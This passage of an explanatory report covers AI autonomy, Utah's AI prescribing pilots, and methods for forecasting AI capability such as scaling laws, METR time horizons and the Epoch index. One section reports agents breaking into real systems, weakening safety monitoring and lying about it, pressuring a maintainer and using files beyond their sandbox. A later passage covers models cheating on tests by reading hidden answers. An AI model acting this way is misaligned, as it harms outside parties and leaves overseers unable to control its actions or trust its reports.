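| Chatbot | Broad but uneven | Low | Writes each request |
| Coding agent | About the same as the chatbot's, if both use the same model | High within a project | Sets the goal and reviews the changes |

A thermostat is autonomous but not very capable, while AlphaFold is very capable but not autonomous, so neither property guarantees the other. The thermostat also fits the usual description of autonomous AI, since it takes thousands of steps towards a goal with almost no human involvement, but nobody would call it a stage between basic and advanced AI. The description of the autonomous stage therefore has to include some capability, at least enough to choose between different actions when circumstances change.

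The DeepMind table gives protein folding as an example of level 4 autonomy, where the AI leads the work. But AlphaFold predicts a structure only when a biologist requests one, which is closer to level 2. The higher rating makes sense only if it reflects how much of the intellectual work the AI does, which is capability rather than autonomy.

The chatbot and the coding agent are the most informative pair because they can use the same model and differ only in the software around it. This partly supports Feng and colleagues, but the same software would have achieved little with a model from 2020, which would soon have lost track of the task.

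### Utah's prescribing pilot

In a Utah trial, a regulator deliberately raised an AI system's autonomy. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering adults in the state acne prescriptions from an AI, without a visit to a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the AI uses facial images and clinical information to choose from preapproved treatments. It cannot prescribe oral medicines or treat severe acne.

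For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. The AI then issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews each decision afterwards, up to the 500th. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, instead reports that two physicians approve each early prescription and that the later sample is 10% of each month's total. A physician also reviews every case involving a side effect.

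To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The AI does not have to improve. According to Nolla Health, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations before the pilot, so it apparently met the agreement target from the start. The pilot gives the state more evidence about the same ability, and the state decides how much supervision that evidence justifies.

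For rare harms, the evidence will still be limited. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 500 patients and no events, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. A risk that high may be acceptable for an acne cream but would not be for a drug that a million people take.

Agreement with physicians is also an uncertain measure, because physicians disagree with each other. Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals its AI recommended in the first five months. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them considered the renewal appropriate. Doctronic would therefore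 meet Nolla Health's 95% target only if the second physician's reviews counted.

The state also chose different amounts of supervision for the two companies. In Doctronic's pilot, which covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The larger numbers are reasonable for a longer list of drugs and more serious illnesses, but they don't follow from any fact about either AI.

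Neither scale of autonomy fits the acne pilot well. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in Utah is the patient. The patient's role is the same in all three stages, so on a strict reading the AI's autonomy never changes. The physician's role does change, but the physician is neither the user nor the developer. If we count the physician as the user, the pilot starts at level 4, with an approver, and ends close to level 5. In the DeepMind table, that much autonomy would be reserved for a very capable system, but this one only has to choose from a short list. In Feng and colleagues' terms, it has high autonomy and little agency, and the limited agency is a large part of why the autonomy is tolerable.

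The law also limits autonomy, so an AI system might be able to prescribe safely and still not be allowed to. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes state rules for 12 months, and only for the service that Nolla Health proposed. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause. The agreement also leaves federal law in force. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke questioned whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

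### Agents that exceed their limits

The assumption that people have so far decided how much autonomy each system gets became harder to defend in 2026, when several organisations disclosed that agents had acted beyond what anyone had authorised.

Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did. It still judged their behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

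By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later it disclosed two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have just been too persistent, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

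The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and put pressure on the person who maintained it. The institute found no resulting harm. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, so a misunderstanding about whether the target was real cannot fully explain the behavior. Because the testers had switched off some safeguards, the result does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

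These cases are hard to fit into a definition based on design. An agent that weakens its own monitoring has more autonomy than its developer gave it, but its designed level has not changed. One could reply that the SAE scale works the same way. A level 2 car that fails to hand control back to its driver is still a level 2 car, though a faulty one. Similarly, Anthropic's configuration error was a human mistake about access, and better engineering would have kept the models off the internet.

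This reply explains the access the agents had, but not how they behaved. A car with a fault does not look for another way to reach its destination, whereas these agents found actions their developers had not planned for. It is more useful to record both the level of autonomy that people granted an agent and the level it exercised. Developers choose the first, but the second also depends on the model's capability and on how training has shaped its behaviour.

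The evidence doesn't show that the gap between the two steadily widens as models improve, although a more capable agent can find more ways around a restriction. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside its boundaries in 39% of scenarios, while its more capable successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in only 3.1% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

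Such tests may make a model look better than it is if the model suspects it is being watched. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. This is a problem for Feng and colleagues' certificates, which depend on an agent behaving the same way after the test as during it.

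### Which steps are necessary

One part of the sequence does seem necessary. An agent needs considerable capability before it can do long, open-ended work without help, because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes. It will complete 10 steps without an error about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. To complete 100 steps 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. Real agents can correct some of their errors, but doing so also takes capability.

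The requirement is much weaker where something else catches the errors or limits the damage. Lean rejected every invalid proof in the Fermat project, so the agents could fail many times without spoiling the result. In Utah, the short list of treatments rules out the worst prescriptions. AI can therefore work autonomously sooner on tasks with a reliable checker or a narrow set of actions, but this is little evidence that it is ready to work alone on other tasks.

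It is less clear that autonomy has to come before advanced AI. Skilled work includes running projects that last for months, so a system that could not do this alone would fail METR's definition of AGI and probably any definition that covers most cognitive work. In that sense, advanced AI must be able to act autonomously. But a company could restrict it to answering questions, which would make it both basic and advanced.

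Agents have nevertheless come before advanced AI, for ordinary commercial reasons. A company can sell an agent that does a few jobs well long before it has a system that can do most jobs, and customers will pay to spend less time supervising. A strict law or a serious accident could change the order by keeping very capable systems under close control. Forecasts of advanced AI should therefore rest on what systems can do when people let them work alone. A forecast of when autonomous AI will be common in medicine must also predict what regulators and insurers will decide.

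## Projecting measured trends

The simplest way to forecast what AI systems will be able to do is extrapolation, which means measuring something repeatedly, fitting a curve to the results and extending the curve. Some forecasters extrapolate inputs, chiefly the compute that developers use for training, and estimate what abilities will result. Trends in compute are fairly steady, but predicting abilities from them requires an extra assumption about how the two are related. Other forecasters avoid that assumption by extrapolating measurements of the abilities themselves, such as the length of the tasks that agents can finish alone, but AI systems keep becoming too capable for the tests that measure them.

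### Compute and scaling laws

*Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) estimated that the compute used to train the largest models grew 4 to 5 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. At 4.5 times a year, compute grows more than 1,800-fold in five years. Developers achieved this growth by buying more chips, using better ones and training for longer. They cannot raise spending at that pace indefinitely, because a single training run would eventually cost more than any company could pay. The trend must therefore slow eventually unless chips improve much faster than they have.

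A scaling law connects compute to a model's prediction error. This error, or loss, is high when the model gave the word that actually came next a low probability. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along smooth curves as developers increase a model's size, data and compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula:

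*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other four symbols are constants. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated from their experiments that *E* is 1.69, *A* is 406.4, *B* is 410.7, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28.

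Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens of training data. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to trade model size against data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and increased the data only 1.8 times. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla also did better on most tests of ability. Developers had spent two years making models too large for their data because they relied on Kaplan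 and colleagues' formula, which had fitted the original experiments well.

The formula also predicts that loss falls slowly with scale. Making both Chinchilla and its training data ten times larger would take 100 times the compute and lower the predicted loss from 1.94 to 1.81. That means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token would rise from about 14% to about 16%. The formula does not predict whether such a model could repair an online shop's payment code, and some abilities seem to appear abruptly while loss declines smoothly. Many of the gains since 2024 have come from two things the formula leaves out, namely training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and the extra compute that reasoning systems use before they answer.

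### Biological anchors

To predict from compute trends when AI will reach a given capability, a forecaster needs to know how much compute that capability requires. Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. Transformative AI here means AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution.

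One anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the total is 10²⁴. Another was all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. These figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Cotra put most of the weight on estimates between them, which were based on the compute needed to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size.

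Cotra then projected when someone could afford that much compute. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would keep growing until it reached about 1% of the American economy. For each year, the model gave the probability that the affordable amount would exceed the required amount, and the median date was about 2052.

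The result depends heavily on these rates. Suppose transformative AI needs 100 million times more compute than anyone can afford today, a gap of about 27 doublings. Suppose also that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, better algorithms halve the compute required every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years. Together, these trends provide 1.3 doublings a year and close the gap in about 20 years. But Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024) estimated that algorithms had been halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, with the other two trends unchanged, the gap closes in about 11 years.

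Cotra moved the median to about 2040 in a 2022 update, partly because of the pace of progress since 2020 and partly because the original target had been higher than necessary. AI that could do most AI research might be easier to train and still be enough to bring about the rest.

In 2021 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the whole method, arguing that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that knowing how much one used barely helps to predict how much the other will need. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were meant to give rough bounds on the date. These bounds are loose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, some 20 times the brain's total up to the age of 32, and GPT-4 was not close to transformative. Cotra had adjusted the lifetime anchor upwards for this sort of reason.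 The evolutionary anchor is so high that it rules out very little. The model's lasting contribution was to make forecasters state their assumptions separately, so that others could correct the rate of algorithmic progress without discarding everything else.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures ability directly, using a time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI agent completes with a given success rate. Length means the time a human expert would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

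METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, its length is two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

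Each agent attempts each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*x*/*h*)^*s*)

*P* is the probability of success, *x* is the length of the task, and *s* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *x* equals *h*, *P* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The curve depends on the ratio of *x* to *h*, so a task twice as long as the horizon has the same chance of success whether the horizon is ten minutes or ten hours.

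Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and *s* is 0.6. It would succeed on about 30% of tasks that take a person 48 hours and about 80% of those that take 1.2 hours, so it would still fail about one in five tasks that are a tenth as long as its horizon.

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An experienced employee might need much less time.

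### Version 1.1 and the size of the error

In January 2026, METR expanded its tests from 170 tasks to 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the number of tasks estimated to take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only five of the 31. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

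As a result, recent progress looked faster. Over the whole period from 2019, the estimated doubling time was still 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days under the old version to 131, and for models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The models had not changed, so this part of the apparent acceleration came from METR's choice of tasks. ryan_greenblatt (2025) had estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time on the older tests was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025, so the earlier data had also suggested some acceleration.

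Horizon estimates also depend on how the curve is fitted. METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest estimated horizon, about 12 hours. The model sometimes failed very easy tasks. If it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen to nine hours, even though it would have performed better. This is because failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve extends to longer tasks. In March, METR also corrected an error in its fitting method, which cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

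Estimates of how long tasks take humans are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to have been overestimated, just as the highest scorers in an exam are more likely to have been lucky. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not exclude a reduction of 60% or none at all.

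Errors of this kind affect the trend less than they affect the individual figures. If METR overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, the ratios between models' horizons would stay the same, and so would the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, because those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this.

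Equal percentage increases in an AI's time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. On METR's 228 tasks, difficulty barely increased across tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Even if the underlying ability grew at a constant rate, the horizon would double faster in the easy range, which would look like an acceleration.

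### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

If a horizon doubles at regular intervals, its future value is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *h*₀ is the horizon today, *t* is the time from now and *d* is the doubling time. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was that of Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. The doubling time makes a large difference within a single year.

| Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months, starting from 5 hours |
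|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours |
| 5.3 months | 24 hours |
| 4 months | 40 hours |
| 2.9 months (METR's trend since 2024) | about 86 hours |

Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes choosing between such rates in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

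Then METR measured Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. To find the doubling time between two models, one rearranges the formula:

*d* = *t* / log₂(*h*/*h*₀)

An increase from five hours to 12 is about 1.26 doublings, so *d* is 2.5 / 1.26, or about two months. At that rate the horizon would pass 300 hours by the end of the year. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66, which gives a doubling time anywhere from about 30 months to about 20 days. The calculation also treats the starting point as exact. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5 was five hours and 20 minutes, slightly longer than 5.3 hours, so the lower end of the interval is compatible with no progress.

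This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because both models attempted the same tasks. If METR's long tasks suited AI unusually well, both horizons would be too high, but the ratio between them would have a smaller error than either. Even so, two neighbouring models can't establish a doubling time, and a forecaster who inferred a doubling time of two months from this pair would have been fitting noise.

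Cotra instead looked at the individual tasks in the suite, which included 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Because it had done so by February, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later. Cotra now guessed that their time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

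METR could not have measured that with its existing tests, which contained no task longer than 30 hours. By May 2026, it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, used new and much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

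If a working week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the outcome was close to the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. The comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks. The January forecast was still reasonably accurate, but it was too low because it stayed close to a long-run average while recent growth was faster. The March correction probably went too far.

### Longer tasks and messier work

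Cotra doubts that the time horizon will stay meaningful as tasks get longer. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month-long project is easier to divide, and people nearly always break up projects that take years of work, so few single tasks are a year long. If agents can reliably do two-week tasks, some of them might plan a large project while others carry out the parts, and there could be almost no limit on the project's total length. Cotra suspects this would not fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

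METR tries to exclude tasks that are too easy to split into smaller ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. This avoids overstating task length but makes suitable long tasks scarce.

A more immediate problem is that software can check the answers to most of the tasks. In November, METR added work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. There is no strong reason to expect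 both kinds of ability to grow at the same rate.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the difference between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work is already enormous. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well the AI tools used by their staff perform on real tasks. Naam compared these figures with horizons he inferred from the models' scores on other benchmarks. For September 2026, the inferred horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes.

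The size of that gap depends partly on Naam's method. When he compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. He also had to convert one benchmark score into another, which adds error. Critics have pointed out that some tasks in real companies may be impossible for anyone. Together, these problems still can't plausibly explain a factor of 30. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result.

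For a forecaster, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If the horizon on real work were always 30 times shorter than on the tests, a forecaster could still use METR's doubling time and start from a lower point. But Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. A few months of data from one company are too little to establish a separate trend, but they are a reason not to read METR's doubling time as the rate at which AI is taking over office work.

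### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is informative only while some models pass and others fail. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach their limit within one to three years, which is too short to show a long-run trend, so it combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each from the results of models tested on several of them.

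The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and *e* is about 2.718. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

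Epoch AI's researchers reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The effect of such a gain varies by benchmark. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A 14-point gain should therefore take a model from 50% to about 95% on ARC-AGI, but only from 50% to 75% on WeirdML.

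In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's previous high of 169, and described the result as above the earlier trend. A week later, Epoch AI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. GPT-5 scored 150 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. A rise of 14 points a year from there gives about 167 or 168 in November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was about half a year ahead of that line.

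Two strong models are weak evidence of a lasting change, but the index can in principle detect one. The fitting process uses no dates or information about compute, so, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out, any steady trend over time comes from the scores themselves, and so would a sudden acceleration. A METR study that Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concluded that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It also concluded that AI's contribution to AI research was probably the main cause.

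The index does not measure how useful a model with a given score would be in practice. A rise from 160 to 170 may not matter as much to an employer as a rise from 150 to 160. Hong found that even the two models at the top of the index fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Predicting when a model will meet that standard requires knowing which score corresponds to it, and that score is unknown because no model has met the standard yet.

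### Saturation, contamination and training for the test

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. Its creators hoped that it would stay difficult for longer than earlier benchmarks had. In early 2025, Phan, Gatti and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools, which may account for some of the gain.

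The score rose by about three percentage points a month. At that rate it would reach 110% by November 2027, which is impossible. An S-shaped curve through the same two scores gives about 95% for that month. On such a curve, a year of equally fast progress adds about 45 points in the middle of the range but only about four once the score has reached 95%. Wrong or ambiguous questions can also keep the best possible score below 100%. A benchmark whose scores have levelled off near the maximum is saturated, and the levelling off does not show that AI has stopped improving.

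The opposite mistake is to take a rising score as proof of rising ability. A score may rise because the model saw the questions in training, a problem called contamination. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have documented it across widely used benchmarks.

Contamination is hard to prove in a particular case. About 15% of METR's tasks were public, so models might have been trained on them. When METR removed these tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven, while most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Almost all the difference came from five public tasks in which an agent has to improve the performance of code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the model was good at similar tasks elsewhere. METR concluded that the scores were probably legitimate and that a few tasks can have a large effect on the horizon.

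A company can also raise its model's score without seeing the questions, by training the model on similar tasks. The model gets better at those tasks, but its score no longer fairly represents its other abilities. Companies advertise their results on the well-known benchmarks that guide forecasts, so the most watched trends are the most exposed to this problem. Sarma and colleagues recommend private questions, new questions every month and regular checks against real work. Each of these protects the measurement, but new questions also make it harder to compare results from year to year, as METR's own revision showed.

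### When extrapolation fails

Extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate, that the measurement will keep its meaning, and that it tracks the ability the forecaster cares about. The argument for trusting extrapolation is that forecasters do not need to know what drives the trend. A forecaster in 2019 could not have foreseen reasoning systems, but extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart would have allowed for some invention with that large an effect.

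Projecting a measured trend fails when one development is much larger than those before it. *Think Fast*, a 2026 study, measured how long a task models could do without writing out any intermediate steps. It used data from 2019 to April 2026, and its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates Astra's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, only months after the last data in the forecast. Astra was far better than earlier models at puzzles that take many dependent steps, and there was no sign of this in the earlier scores.

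Predicting a break in the trend is also risky. Progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than the historical rate but did not include a very large jump, as ryan_greenblatt recounts. There had been reasonable arguments that a large increase in trial-and-error training would produce a sudden jump, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. Extending the recent trend would have produced a better forecast than relying on those arguments.

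Small differences in the growth rate produce very large differences in projections over long periods. Starting from 40 hours, a 3.6-month doubling time gives 400 hours after one year, and a seven-month doubling time gives about 130. After three years, the faster rate gives about 41,000 hours (20 years of full-time work) and the slower rate gives 1,400 hours (about eight months). If AI research by AI shortens the doubling time itself, even the higher figure is too low. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

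A forecaster who wants a date also has to choose a threshold. METR's definition of AGI includes projects that last for months, and three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. Going from 40 hours to 500 would take 3.6 more doublings, or about 13 months at the faster rate and 26 at the slower one. Both dates are close enough to matter for planning. But they apply to well-specified software tasks with a 50% success rate, and an agent that could complete 500-hour tasks of this kind might still be unable to design a test that METR's staff would use.

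## Why a new system's abilities are hard to predict

Measured trends describe averages, but people often need to forecast a particular ability. A forecaster may correctly predict how much compute next year's largest model will use, and even its overall score on dozens of benchmarks, without knowing which tasks it will be the first model to complete. A bank preparing for cyberattacks, for example, needs to know whether the next model can break into a network like its own, which it can't tell from an average score.

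### Prediction error and success on a task

Scaling laws forecast a model's average loss, or prediction error, on ordinary text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) points out that such curves have held while compute grew more than ten-million-fold. But few tokens depend on any one skill, so a large improvement in one skill may barely change the average. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a model improves from guessing among 1,000 possible answers to being certain of the right one. Its error on those tokens falls from 6.9 to zero, but its average loss falls by only 0.0000069, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

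A model's error on a question can also fall a long way without changing its score. Suppose a model always outputs its most probable answer, and its most probable wrong answer has a probability of 30%. If the probability of the right answer rises from 10% to 29%, the model's error falls by almost half, but its output stays wrong until that probability passes 30%.

### The 2022 claim of emergent abilities

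Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As scale increases, the score stays close to what guessing would achieve and then rises well above it. The researchers collected dozens of examples from earlier research, and the table gives the scale at which four of them appeared.

| Ability | Model | Operations used in training | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
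| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| The same with four or five digits | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Gaining from written intermediate steps on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The last example misled GPT-3's developers. Their largest model did no better than chance at comparing word meanings. They suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM later succeeded at the task with the same basic design and about eight times as much compute, which showed that GPT-3 had failed because of its scale.

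Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. An ability that appears at one scale in one family of models may also appear at a different scale in another. LaMDA needed about four times as much compute as GPT-3 before it could do three-digit arithmetic. The tested models were also far apart in size. PaLM's second-largest version had 62 billion weights and its largest had 540 billion, so a gradual improvement between those sizes would have looked like a jump.

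### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument, a score that credits only completely correct answers can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump. When the three researchers rescored the results with continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, most of the curves became smooth. They accepted that some real discontinuities might remain.

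Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of their tasks, they found that loss was already falling in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because many of the jumps occurred on multiple-choice questions, where there is no partly correct answer to reward. They also could not use the falling loss to predict the scale at which the score would start to rise.

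Later work supports both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate points in training on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. It scored them by accuracy, by the probability of the correct answer and by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three measures improved abruptly once loss fell below a certain level, so the threshold remained even under the two continuous measures. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a simpler reason to expect some real thresholds. In the retrieval task it describes, a model needs a minimum number of layers to solve problems of a given difficulty, however researchers score it.

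Schaeffer and colleagues were therefore right about many jumps, but probably not all. Their argument also has a practical limit, because continuous scores may not measure what people need. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the subject, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows steady improvement. It probably shouldn't for a researcher who has the finer measure, but a tax return with 19 of its 20 entries right may be of little use to someone who needs a correct one, and for that person the abrupt change from unusable to usable is real.

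Scoring rules affect recent results too. Evaluators have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated, for instance by finding the expected answer in hidden files. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted such runs as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher estimate is far beyond what METR's tasks could reliably measure. A forecaster who did not know which rule METR had used could mistake a change of rule for a large gain in ability.

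### The arithmetic of many steps

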